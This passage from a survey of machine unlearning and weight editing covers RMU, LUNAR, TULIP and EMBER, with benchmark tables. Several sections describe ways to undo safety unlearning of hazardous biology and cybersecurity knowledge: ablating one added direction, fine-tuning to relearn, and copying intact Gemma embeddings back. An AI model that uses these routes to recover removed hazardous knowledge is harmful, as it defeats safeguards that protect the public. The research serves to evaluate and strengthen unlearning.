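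This result also suggests a problem for ROME and AlphaEdit, which steer their changes toward directions that ordinary text uses little. If rare facts in early layers also sit in such directions, these methods put new facts where they can overwrite rare ones. Neither a sample of Wikipedia nor MMLU would reveal much of this damage.

Parameter decomposition tries to split a model's weights into components that each do one recognizable job. An editor could then delete a component directly from the weights, without a separate dictionary to translate. A matrix can be split into a sum of parts in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each component to the activation features it reads or writes, and report that editing components of Qwen-3-8B has causal effects. *Interpreting Language Model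 Parameters* (2026) presents another method, VPD, which also splits attention layers, and says it will probably need further improvement as models get larger. Both papers' main results concern how models compute, and neither paper shows that deleting components removes a body of knowledge or that the knowledge stays gone after fine-tuning.

### Whether the old knowledge is gone

ROME and directional ablation both destroy information in a narrow sense. Nobody can work out the old value Wk from the matrix ROME produces. Directional ablation likewise makes it impossible to recover dᵀW, which lists how much each neuron wrote along d before the edit.

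But other matrices may hold the same knowledge, and fine-tuning can restore what an edit removes from one matrix. ROME and MEMIT leave the input weights unchanged, so training on text about the subject can undo their edits, as it can when an output vector is zeroed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' relearning test fully reversed MEMIT's edits to Llama.

A low-rank edit is therefore a precise way to change one specified fact when the editor can also list what must stay unchanged. It is a poor way to delete knowledge unless it covers every place where the model stores it. Suslik and colleagues came closest to that by combining SNMF edits across the feed-forward layers with their edits to the embeddings. Fine-tuning then restored only six percentage points of target accuracy on each model, though Gemma's accuracy was still 37.7% after the edit, before any fine-tuning.

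## Editing whole layers

To edit a neuron, an attention head or a feature, an editor first has to find the right one, and that search often fails. Training a whole layer avoids the search. The editor collects examples of the text to forget, defines a loss on the model's activations for that text, and uses gradient descent to adjust every weight in the layer. This works even when the knowledge is spread over thousands of neurons, because the training adjusts all of them. But it can also alter anything else in the layer, and Khoriaty and colleagues object that nobody can tell from the new weights what has changed.

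### How RMU works

The best-known method of this kind is RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with the WMDP questions. It has four steps:

1. Choose a layer and draw a random vector u of length one, which stays fixed during training.
2. Run the model on hazardous text, such as the biology papers behind the WMDP questions. Penalize the distance between the residual stream after the chosen layer and the vector cu, where c is a fixed number.
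3. Run the model on Wikipedia text, and penalize any movement of the stream away from its original value h₀.
4. Update the feed-forward weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it to reduce the combined loss.

With h for the current stream vector and α for the weight of the second penalty, the loss is

loss = average over forget text of ‖h − cu‖² + α × average over retain text of ‖h − h₀‖².

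An earlier version pushed the stream in a direction associated with novices. Li and colleagues then found that the effect came from making the activations longer, regardless of direction. Later layers apparently couldn't process the longer activations.

These were the original results. MT-Bench rates conversation on a scale up to 10.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
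| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

On Zephyr-7B, the best of three older methods lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio only to 43.8%, and its MMLU score fell by seven points. RMU causes small losses on average but large ones on subjects close to the target. Accuracy on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. When Li and colleagues removed knowledge of law instead, accuracy on the neighbouring subject of jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, while MMLU as a whole fell by only four points.

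Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and can apply it just before deploying a model. They report that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the model's WMDP-Cyber score.

RMU is still a standard comparison. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on RMU and one of its variants, and RMU was the strongest existing method that Wang and colleagues tested against SSPU. RMU already brings multiple-choice scores close to chance, so newer methods mostly improve on its precision or its resistance to relearning. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for disturbing activations without regard to the features they contain.

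### One added direction

In Zephyr-7B, the output matrices of three feed-forward blocks contain about 176 million weights. A short calculation suggests why training all of them might still produce a very small edit. At the first step the retain penalty is zero, because the model hasn't changed yet. If k is the list of neuron activations at one token, plain gradient descent changes the chosen layer's output matrix in proportion to

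(cu − h)kᵀ, averaged over the forget text.

When cu is much longer than h, this is roughly u times the average of kᵀ. This rank-one change adds u to the residual stream whenever the neurons fire as they usually do on the forget text. Later steps can complicate the edit, so the calculation doesn't show what a finished RMU model looks like.

In *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) ran Zephyr-7B and its RMU version on hazardous prompts and subtracted one model's average activations from the other's. This gave them one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity. They then stopped the RMU model from writing along either direction. The model had produced gibberish on hazardous prompts, but after this change it gave coherent answers again. It also regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP-Bio and 45% of what it had lost on WMDP-Cyber. Based on the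 scores in the table, a 71% recovery would bring WMDP-Bio accuracy back to about 54%.

The repair recovered only part of the loss. When asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a common drug, the original model named one, but the repaired model wrote fluently that none was known. Arditi and Chughtai suspect that RMU turns the output vectors of useful neurons toward the added direction, which would destroy those neurons' original output, but their preliminary tests were inconclusive. They also note that RMU's code changes only output weights. Fine-tuning can therefore rebuild what RMU removed, as it can with PISCES.

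An undated research note on the personal site duahaulaplanh reports a similar result for Gemma-2-2B, where removing a single direction recovered 74.2% of the lost accuracy on WMDP-Bio and 65.8% on WMDP-Cyber.

The direction may even be partly guessable. Li and colleagues drew the entries of u from between 0 and 1, so u has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with the vector whose entries are all equal. Projecting out that vector would halve the length of u without inspecting the model.

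The added direction also explains some of the evidence that RMU removes knowledge. Li and colleagues attacked the edited Yi-34B with an automated search for a string of tokens that would extract an answer. The search failed after 2,500 steps, although it had succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that the edit reduces the gradients that guide this kind of search to nearly zero. If every hazardous prompt produces nearly the same vector cu, changing a token makes almost no difference to later layers. The search could therefore fail even if the model still has the knowledge.

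Multiple-choice scores near chance are ambiguous for a similar reason. A model that answers A to most questions will score near 25% whether or not it still has the knowledge being tested. Farrell and colleagues found that after RMU, gemma-2b-it chose option A on 62% of the questions, up from 25%.

### Sending forget text to "I don't know"

RMU's gibberish tells a user that something is wrong with the model. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, try to make the model say that it can't answer. Their method retrains one feed-forward output matrix:

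1. Collect prompts that the model already declines, either harmful requests or questions about invented things, such as the capital of a country that doesn't exist.
2. At the chosen layer, compute the feed-forward block's average output on these prompts and on the forget set. Subtract the second average from the first to get a vector r.
3. Train the output matrix so that the block writes its old output plus r on the forget set, and its old output on the retain set.

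Shen and colleagues point out that the third step is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. Leaving out a small term that stabilizes the calculation, the change to the matrix works out as

D = r(M⁻¹s)ᵀ,

where s is the sum of the neuron activations k over the forget text, and M is the sum of kkᵀ over both sets. This has rank one and nearly the same form as ROME's edit, with r in place of the correction for a single fact. In Llama2-7B the matrix has about 45 million weights, but the ideal LUNAR edit adds just one direction to its output.

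The researchers tested LUNAR on PISTOL, a set of questions about invented contracts. Let F be the share of the correct answers' words that the edited model reproduces on the forget set, and R the share on the retain set. Their deviation score is

100 × √(F² + (1 − R)²),

so lower is better.

| Method | Llama2-7B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without the forget set | 34.1 | 26.1 | 33.0 |
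| Training to prefer refusals | 22.8 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| LUNAR, one layer | 7.8 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| LUNAR, several layers | 8.0 | 6.0 | 10.1 |

LUNAR scores far better than a model that was not trained on the contracts, so the score doesn't measure closeness to such a model. When asked for the date of a contract, the model without that training made one up, and invented answers can share words with real ones. LUNAR's model replied that it could not determine the date. That reply may be better for a product, but producing it is a different goal from matching a model that was not trained on the contracts.

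Shen and colleagues also tried several attacks. Skipping the edited layers raised F on Llama2-7B only from 0.007 to 0.117, and subtracting r from the activations recovered nothing. They suggest that activations leading to refusal cover a broad region, so training never reaches the exact target and subtracting r doesn't restore the original activations. But an outside test in 2026 recovered knowledge that LUNAR was supposed to have removed.

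### Early layers or late ones

The right layer for RMU depends on c. Huu-Tien and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at every layer from 3 to 31 with c fixed at 6.5. It worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed at later layers. The stream gets longer with depth, and once it was longer than c, training left it almost unchanged. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, replaces c with a multiple of the stream's original length. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, it lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 15.6 points more than RMU did.

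Even with this correction, the late layers were mostly poor choices. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, then on MMLU, after applying Adaptive RMU at selected layers of three other models.

| Layer | Llama-3-8B | Yi-6B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 71.2% / 62.0% | 64.8% / 60.0% | 67.3% / 58.7% |
| 3 | 46.4% / 60.7% | 65.0% / 60.1% | 28.0% / 54.5% |
| 6 | 27.8% / 60.7% | 27.8% / 51.4% | 27.5% / 55.8% |
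| 8 | 33.7% / 60.1% | 63.3% / 59.9% | 24.5% / 47.3% |
| 13 | 65.2% / 61.5% | 26.0% / 57.0% | 37.7% / 55.9% |
| 17 | 35.5% / 61.3% | 30.3% / 45.4% | 27.4% / 56.7% |
| 21 | 33.7% / 60.8% | 41.0% / 59.3% | 42.0% / 58.1% |
| 25 | 69.6% / 61.9% | 39.2% / 59.4% | 57.5% / 58.6% |
| 31 | 70.4% / 62.1% | 64.8% / 60.1% | 66.0% / 58.2% |

Late edits preserved MMLU scores mainly because they removed little. Among the layers where editing brought both biology and cybersecurity accuracy below 30%, MMLU fell least at layer 6 in Llama (1.3 points), layer 13 in Yi (3.0) and layer 17 in Mistral (2.0). Neighbouring layers can give very different results. Editing layer 8 of Yi had little effect, while editing either layer 7 or layer 9 lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 26%. Editing layer 11 of Mistral cut MMLU accuracy to 35.1%. Huu-Tien and colleagues used the same settings at every layer, so tuning them for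 each layer might reduce some of these differences.

Other searches also found that early or middle layers work best, though they disagree on which. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) searched layers 3 to 17 of Llama-3-8B for ordinary RMU and settled on layer 3. Most combinations of settings either did nothing or did serious damage. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared layers 11, 22 and 33, found training at layer 33 notably unstable, and recommends middle layers as the default. When Wang and colleagues steered dictionary features at six layers of a Gemma model, layer 3 produced the most forgetting and deeper layers produced progressively less. Guo and colleagues' success with early lookup layers fits this pattern. Still, an editor can't simply copy a layer number from another model. These searches also measure accuracy right after the edit, so the layer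 that scores best may not be the one that best resists relearning.

The retain set can matter more than the layer. When Huu-Tien and colleagues changed the retain set from Wikipedia to biology and cybersecurity texts that excluded the hazardous topics, Adaptive RMU had almost no effect on Zephyr-7B at most layers. At layers 6 and 10, it lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy to below 30%, but MMLU accuracy also fell to about 30%. With Wikipedia, the training seems to have relied more on the difference between technical writing and encyclopedia articles than on the difference between hazardous and harmless biology. That would also explain why RMU damages the model's knowledge of virology.

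### One layer or several

RMU measures its forget loss at one layer but updates three. Li and colleagues found this sufficient, and it saves memory. They warn that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it because it changes so few layers. The token embeddings and the layers before the edit still process hazardous text as they did originally, and the embeddings may hold part of the knowledge.

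For LUNAR, Shen and colleagues recommend editing several layers so that an attacker can't bypass the edit by skipping one layer. On PISTOL, doing so barely changed the deviation score in Llama2-7B and Gemma-7B, but raised it from 5.9 to 10.1 in Qwen2-7B. On TOFU, the score changed by at most 0.9 in any model.

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *TULIP* that the layer to edit should vary from one input to the next. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and another on everything except the forget set. They then ran the second copy on the forget questions, replacing its stream vector at the last token with the first copy's vector from the same layer. Without the replacement, the second copy predicted 61% of the answer tokens, presumably including many easy ones. With it, the second copy predicted all of them. A middle layer's vector therefore contained the answer, and the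 later layers of a model that had never learned the fact could output it. The earliest layer from which the replacement always worked varied widely between questions.

An editor doesn't have a never-trained copy of the model, so TULIP estimates that layer differently. It applies the final unembedding matrix to the residual stream after every layer and finds the earliest layer at which the correct token ranks first and stays first through all later layers. Training then makes the stream at that layer perpendicular to the token's unembedding vector, while a retain penalty discourages changes to every layer's activations on other text. The gradient reaches only the layers up to that one.

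The table gives forget quality on TOFU, which is the p-value of a test comparing the edited model with one never trained on the data to be forgotten. A value near 1 means the test finds no difference. Utility is the average word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on questions it should still answer.

| Method | 1% forgotten | 5% forgotten | 10% forgotten | Utility at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
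| Negative preference optimization | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| RMU | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| LUNAR | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| TULIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

Part of the decline from left to right comes from the test. The three forget sets contain 40, 200 and 400 questions, and a larger sample makes the same difference easier to detect. Comparisons within each column are fairer, and TULIP has the best score in all three. But on Llama-3.2-3B with 10% forgotten, LUNAR scored 0.37 and TULIP 0.16, although LUNAR's utility was lower. On PISTOL with Llama2-7B, LUNAR had an excellent deviation score of 7.8 but a forget quality of only 0.08, compared with TULIP's 0.80.

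TULIP's transplant experiment resembles causal tracing, which Hase and colleagues found to be a poor guide to where an edit works. Kim and colleagues provide more direct evidence for their approach by reporting that choosing the layer for each input also improves other unlearning methods. But TULIP's loss only requires the stream to stop pointing toward one answer token at one layer, so a model could satisfy it while keeping the fact in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't reveal. Kim and colleagues found that the edit withstands reworded questions and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, but neither test retrains the model to check whether the fact survives in such a form.

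## Comparing units on the same task

Scores for different units usually come from papers that used different models, targets, questions and amounts of tuning, so comparing them doesn't show which unit is better. A few studies hold the task fixed and change only the edit, or come close to doing so.

### Four kinds of edit on eighteen concepts

Suslik and colleagues erased 18 concepts, one at a time, from Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The concepts included Harry Potter, golf, heroin and the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers compared four kinds of edit:

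- RMU trains whole layers to scramble activations on the target text.
- CRISP trains the weights so that chosen SAE features fire less.
- SNMF removes factorized directions from the feed-forward weights.
- EMBER, their new method, edits token embeddings, either alone or together with one of the others.

They tried 144 combinations of settings for each of the first three methods and eight strengths for EMBER. They chose the settings using one set of multiple-choice questions and tested them on another. The table gives percentages, with Gemma first and Llama second.

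| Edit | Target accuracy | Similar topics | MMLU | Target accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 / 84.4 | 89.2 / 92.4 | 54.2 / 65.0 | – |
| EMBER | 49.4 / 45.8 | 86.4 / 85.4 | 53.7 / 63.6 | – |
| SNMF | 43.7 / 43.8 | 69.9 / 75.1 | 48.4 / 58.7 | – |
| SNMF + EMBER | 37.7 / 29.1 | 77.8 / 76.4 | 51.0 / 60.4 | 44 / 35 |
| CRISP | 32.9 / 36.9 | 70.9 / 76.6 | 52.6 / 59.3 | 55 / 76 |
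| CRISP + EMBER | 29.2 / 26.9 | 82.0 / 79.2 | 53.2 / 60.4 | 42 / 52 |
| RMU | 43.4 / 22.8 | 72.4 / 78.0 | 50.3 / 62.2 | 56 / 70 |
| RMU + EMBER | 29.9 / 22.2 | 80.8 / 81.6 | 51.8 / 62.0 | 47 / 47 |

Without EMBER, CRISP removed the most knowledge from Gemma and RMU removed the most from Llama, so the results don't show that either features or layers are generally better to edit. Adding EMBER lowered target accuracy in all six cases and preserved more knowledge of similar topics.

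The second improvement is surprising because an extra edit would normally do more damage. A likely explanation is that the search could choose gentler settings for the main method once EMBER did part of the removal. The results on open-ended questions support this. Adding EMBER to CRISP raised Gemma's open-ended target accuracy from 2.1% to 10.1%, and adding it to RMU raised Llama's from 4.2% to 8.1%. The rows with and without EMBER therefore probably differ in the main method's settings as well as in the embeddings.

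### How EMBER works

Edits to feed-forward blocks leave the embedding of a word like "Hogwarts" as it was. If that embedding already places the word near "Dumbledore" and "Voldemort", the model keeps a start on relearning the subject. EMBER tries to remove what such embeddings share:

1. Factorize the embeddings of all tokens in 300 sentences about the target and 300 neutral sentences. This gives 100 directions for Gemma and 200 for Llama, each with a coefficient for every token.
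2. For each direction, divide the average size of its coefficients on tokens found only in the target text by the average on tokens found only in the neutral text. Keep directions for which this ratio is above 2.
3. Have a language model describe each remaining direction from its tokens, without giving it the name of the target. Then ask it whether the description fits the target. On average, 1.7 directions per concept passed for Gemma and 2.6 for Llama.
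4. Subtract these directions from the embeddings of the target's tokens, with a strength δ.

With δ = 1, the edit subtracts exactly the part of the embedding that the factorization attributes to the concept. Larger values push the embedding past zero along the concept's direction. For example, if a token's embedding is (1, 0.2) and the second axis is the concept's direction, it becomes (1, 0) with δ = 1 and (1, −1.8) with δ = 10. Suslik and colleagues tried values up to 200 and found that erasure improved rapidly until about 50.

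### Do embeddings store the knowledge?

Two control experiments changed the same tokens' embeddings, one by replacing each with the average over the whole vocabulary and the other by adding random noise scaled to the size of EMBER's edit. On Llama, target accuracy fell from 84.4% to 69.6% with the average, 76.9% with noise, and 45.8% with EMBER. Suslik and colleagues conclude that the direction of the edit matters, and the comparison with noise supports this.

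Replacing embeddings with an average embedding lowered accuracy by 15 points on Llama and 11 on Gemma, while EMBER lowered it by 39 and 24. If EMBER worked by deleting stored knowledge, the average embedding should have lowered accuracy at least as much, because it contains nothing specific to the token and so deletes everything the original embedding held about the target. Much of EMBER's effect probably comes from pushing embeddings away from the concept, which would give later layers misleading input. Farrell and colleagues found something similar with dictionary features, where setting a feature to zero did little but clamping it to a negative value changed the answer.

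The method used to find the directions also matters. Suslik and colleagues repeated the embedding edit on eight concepts with directions from SAEs. An SAE trained on Gemma's residual stream had usable features for only four concepts, and erasing those four concepts gave a harmonic-mean score of 0.28 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for EMBER. For Harry Potter, EMBER found a direction shared by names such as Hogwarts and Hermione, while the SAE's features concerned magic in general. SAEs trained directly on the embeddings covered more concepts but scored 0.41 on Gemma and 0.25 on Llama, compared with 0.72 and 0.79 for EMBER on the same concepts. The researchers had to use a different rule to select SAE features, which may explain some of the gap.

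EMBER changed at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for any concept. The edited models could mostly still handle words that also have uses outside the target concept. After the removal of Harry Potter, for example, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry. The models had more trouble with words closely tied to the target. After the removal of Valentine's Day, Llama described the scent of a rose normally but fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic movie. Edits without EMBER showed the same pattern, so the embedding changes aren't the only cause.

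EMBER has several limits. It edits English tokens, so a question in another language may reach the knowledge through tokens it didn't edit. Gemma normally uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but EMBER edits only the input copy because small changes to the output copy badly damaged the model's writing. Anyone with Gemma's weights could therefore undo the edit by copying the intact embeddings back from the output matrix. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't have this problem because its two matrices are separate. Both models are also small by current standards.

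### What fine-tuning brought back

In the relearning test on Llama, adding EMBER lowered target accuracy from 70% to 47% for RMU and from 76% to 52% for CRISP. SNMF with EMBER had the lowest accuracy, at 35%.

A smaller experiment shows how much each part contributes. Suslik and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds on five of the concepts. The table gives target accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

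| Edit | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 52.1% → 57.4% | 40.8% → 52.6% |
| SNMF | 48.1% → 54.1% | 45.0% → 54.2% |
| SNMF + EMBER | 40.1% → 47.0% | 31.9% → 40.8% |
| CRISP | 39.4% → 62.6% | 32.6% → 74.2% |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9% → 47.5% | 26.1% → 50.2% |
| RMU | 44.8% → 58.9% | 23.0% → 67.9% |
| RMU + EMBER | 31.8% → 51.8% | 22.7% → 44.8% |

On Llama, RMU looked far better than EMBER before fine-tuning but far worse afterwards. SNMF regained about nine points with or without EMBER, so the main benefit of combining them was a lower starting point. A lower starting point was also the main benefit of adding EMBER to RMU on Gemma. RMU regained 14 points alone and 20 with EMBER, but the combination still ended lower. For RMU and CRISP on Llama, adding EMBER roughly halved the points regained.

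Some of this resistance could come from damage to the model's ability to read the edited tokens. If the model can no longer process "Hogwarts" properly, it will do worse at both learning from a paragraph about Hogwarts and answering a question that contains the word, even if its feed-forward layers still hold the answer. Asking about the target without using any edited token would help distinguish this damage from removal of the knowledge itself.

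### Isolating one attribute

Some benchmarks test a narrower ability that precise editing needs, which is changing one attribute of a subject without changing the others. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, used Llama2-7B and five kinds of subject, including cities, verbs and Nobel laureates. For a city, the test works like this:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of".
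2. At the last token of the city's name, replace the part of the residual stream that supposedly represents the continent with the same part from a prompt about Tokyo.
3. Check that the answer changes to "Asia".
4. Make the same replacement in a prompt about the language people speak in Paris, and check that the answer is still "French".

The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the chosen attribute and one for preserving the rest. An edit that did nothing would score about 50%, since it would always fail at the first and succeed at the second.

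Huang and colleagues compared individual coordinates of the residual stream with directions found by training. They call the coordinates neurons, but these are not MLP neurons. They also compared two training objectives, which lets readers separate the effect of the unit from that of the objective. Each cell gives the score on new subjects, then on new prompts.

| Unit | Trained only to change the attribute | Also trained to preserve the others |
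|---|---|---|
| Stream coordinates | 52.2% / 49.8% | 53.7% / 53.9% |
| Trained directions | 56.5% / 57.3% | 60.1% / 65.6% |

Switching from coordinates to directions gained 4 to 12 points, and adding the second objective gained 2 to 8. The second objective helped directions more than coordinates, perhaps because directions give training more freedom to satisfy both objectives.

SAE features scored only 48.6% and 46.8%, but the comparison was unfair because Huang and colleagues chose the features with a classifier that predicted the attribute, but chose the coordinates by the effect of replacing them. Some pairs of attributes, such as a city's country and language, were hard to separate with every supervised method. That difficulty probably comes from the model, so an editor can't avoid it by choosing another unit.

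*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, removed the unfairness. It used public SAEs and applied the same procedure to learn which coordinates or which SAE features to replace. The table shows its results on the city questions at the best layer, for Gemma-2-2B and then Llama-3.1-8B.

| Unit | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directions | 85% / 83% | 67% / 64% | 70% / 70% |
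| Stream coordinates | 71% / 80% | 65% / 59% | 58% / 64% |
| SAE features | 72% / 72% | 56% / 57% | 59% / 57% |
| Whole stream vector | 62% / 62% | 57% / 53% | 56% / 57% |

SAE features beat plain coordinates by one point in two of the six comparisons and did worse in the other four by 2 to 9 points. They did no better overall on the benchmark's other tasks, such as multiple-choice questions. Unlike the other units, trained directions had the advantage of being trained for the attribute in question, whereas SAEs learn their features before anyone has chosen a target. Trained directions should therefore work better for a well-specified attribute with plenty of labeled examples. The comparison is weaker evidence about a target like Harry Potter, for which nobody has a complete list of attributes and correct answers.

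Improving how directions are trained can raise scores more than switching to a different unit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the same benchmark. One team added a simple nonlinear function to the training of directions, which raised Llama's best score for countries from 64% to 79%. Switching from coordinates to ordinary trained directions had gained only five points in the same case. However, Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible method may learn the attribute itself instead of finding where the model represents it. An edit based on such a direction could fail because the model might not use that direction.

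Evaluations of SAEs need similar controls. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs whose directions stay close to their random starting values score close to fully trained SAEs on several common tests.

RAVEL and MIB measure how well a unit isolates an attribute by replacing activations while the model runs. They don't test whether a permanent edit along the same unit would survive fine-tuning. The best layer for isolating an attribute may also differ from the best layer for editing it. Huang and colleagues found that attributes separated gradually with depth and were most distinct around layer 16 of 32, while Guo and colleagues got their best edits in much earlier layers.

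### Repairing a physics model

*Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (November 2026) compares permanent edits on a task with a precise measure of success. The model, OmniLearned, classifies jets, sprays of particles from collisions. At the chosen setting, it accepted 80% of the jets produced by W bosons. Adding one photon with 0.1% of a jet's momentum lowered this to 54%, although such a faint particle should make almost no difference. The researchers traced the problem to training on two datasets, one of which included fainter particles than the other. The model had learned to treat a faint neutral particle as a sign of which dataset a jet came from.

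In the smallest version, three attention heads accounted for most of the unwanted response. The researchers trained an SAE on the input to each head and found a feature that fired on faint neutral particles. They then made a rank-one change to each head, removing the feature's direction from the weights that help determine what the head attends to. Editing one head left 53% of the unwanted response, editing two left 37%, and editing all three left 11%.

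The researchers also looked for single neurons that could do the same job. Some accounted for up to 12% of the response, but none fired on most faint neutral particles without also firing on ordinary ones. The researchers didn't edit any neurons, so the study doesn't show how well editing a group of them would have worked.

They compared the SAE edit with fine-tuning low-rank additions to the attention weights, and with edits written by AI agents. The agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5, could inspect the weights and query an evaluation tool up to 50 times, but couldn't use gradients. In the version shown here, the agents could also look up the output that a correctly repaired model should give. The last two columns describe the small model.

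| Edit | Unwanted response left (small / medium / large model) | Response to real physical changes | Numbers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE directions | 11% / 35% / 58% | 78% of normal | 1,533 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 6% / 3% / 5% | 90% | 63,240 |
| Agents | 5% / 3% / 4% | 101% | 10,122 |

The SAE edit made the smallest change but got worse as the models grew, because larger models spread the response over more heads. In the largest model, which has 400 million parameters, no head carried more than 25% of the response. Fine-tuning and the agents didn't have to identify the heads involved first. Edits that depend on finding a few critical parts may have the same problem in language models, which are much larger.

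A different test reversed part of the ranking. The researchers trained a new output layer on each repaired small model to predict a jet's mass. A faint photon shifted this prediction by 10.6 GeV (a unit of mass in particle physics) before any repair, by 5.0 after fine-tuning, and by 1.1 after either the SAE edit or the agents' edits. Fine-tuning had evidently fixed the original classifier's answers better than it fixed the internal representation that other outputs share.

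The study also varies which weights fine-tuning can change while keeping the training objective fixed. In this comparison, restricting the edit to the attention weights clearly reduced the damage. When fine-tuning could change the whole body of the model and its classifier, the response to real physical changes fell from 90% of normal to 42%, and slightly more of the unwanted response remained (10% compared with 6%).

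### Separating the unit from the training and the tuning

The questions used to tune the methods can change which one looks best. Suslik and colleagues repeated their experiment on eight concepts, this time using open-ended questions to choose each method's settings. They also included PISCES, which they had left out of the main comparison because it targets generation. The table gives target accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

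| Method | Gemma, tuned on multiple choice | Gemma, tuned on open-ended | Llama, tuned on multiple choice | Llama, tuned on open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 43.2% | 41.5% | 25.2% | 24.2% |
| CRISP | 28.7% | 58.5% | 38.3% | 61.0% |
| SNMF | 45.2% | 57.2% | 38.2% | 65.3% |
| PISCES | 60.5% | 66.8% | 51.5% | 76.0% |

On Gemma, CRISP was 14 points better than RMU when tuning used multiple-choice questions and 17 points worse when it used open-ended ones, although each method's unit stayed the same. Depending on which format it used for tuning, a paper could have concluded that training with features beats training layers, or the opposite. Differences of this size between separately published methods are therefore weak evidence about which unit works better.

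The relearning results depend more on how a method changes the weights than on which unit it edits. CRISP works with features and RMU with layers, but both use gradient training, and fine-tuning on Llama restored over 40 points for each. SNMF and EMBER calculate their edits directly from chosen directions and regained only about 10 points. Suslik and colleagues suggest that finding and directly editing the relevant parts is inherently more robust than training. MEMIT is a counterexample. It also calculates its edit with a formula, yet Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that fine-tuning fully reversed it on Llama. SNMF changes both input and output weights across many layers, while MEMIT changes only output weights in a few, so how much of the model is edited may matter as much as whether the method avoids training.

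The choice of unit most clearly affects precision. RAVEL shows that directions isolate attributes better than coordinates under the same objective, and the physics study shows that limiting which weights may change protects other behavior. Neither result is a reason to prefer SAE features in particular. Researchers could test whether the unit also affects relearning by applying one objective to neurons, heads, directions and layers in turn, giving each the same amount of tuning, and fine-tuning all the edited models on the same text.

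## Testing whether the knowledge was removed or hidden

An edited model can fail a test because it has lost the knowledge, or because something keeps the knowledge out of its answers. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone. To find out, since 2024 they have retrained edited models, examined their internal activity, restored parts of that activity, and varied the questions. Most of the editing methods they tested hid at least some of the knowledge they appeared to remove.

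### Training on some facts and asking about others

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger published a relearning test in October 2024. According to 新智元, they let an attacker fine-tune an edited model on some of the facts it should have lost, then asked the model about other such facts that could not be inferred from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

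The result depends on how the developer splits the facts between fine-tuning and testing. Suppose a developer deletes the birthdays of 100 people from a model, then fine-tunes it on 50 of them and asks about the other 50. The model can't work out one stranger's birthday from another's, so if it gets the other 50 right, the answers must still have been in its weights after the deletion.

Ordinary knowledge is harder to split so that one part doesn't reveal the answers for the other. In Guo and colleagues' test on whole sports, half of the athletes revealed the answer for the rest. Fine-tuning can also raise scores without restoring any knowledge, as Feng and colleagues found with Phi-1.5.

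A recovery figure like 88% also includes lucky guesses. If the questions had four options and the original model got 80% of them right, 88% recovery would mean a score of 70.4%. But a model that knew nothing would get 25% by guessing. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives a recovery of 45.4 out of 55 points, or about 83%. The correction is small here, but it matters more when the original model was only slightly better than guessing.

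Fine-tuning on one fact can restore another if the same mechanism hides both, because weakening that mechanism can expose them both. If the edit had destroyed each fact separately, retraining one would not restore the other.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an edit can also slow relearning by blocking gradients or damaging the model.

### Right answers inside unlearned models

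Shone and Dunlap looked for hidden knowledge without retraining the models. They examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget the material behind WMDP-Cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. 新智元 reports the numbers.

The usual test asks for a letter from A to D, and some of the 23 models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. 14 of the 23 models still gave the highest probability to the right answer on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

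The model could rank some of those right answers first without any knowledge of cybersecurity, because the wording of an answer can make it more probable. Counting only questions the original model got right favors questions with such clues. Still, the clues would have to be strong to put the right answer first more than half the time, since chance alone would do so a quarter of the time.

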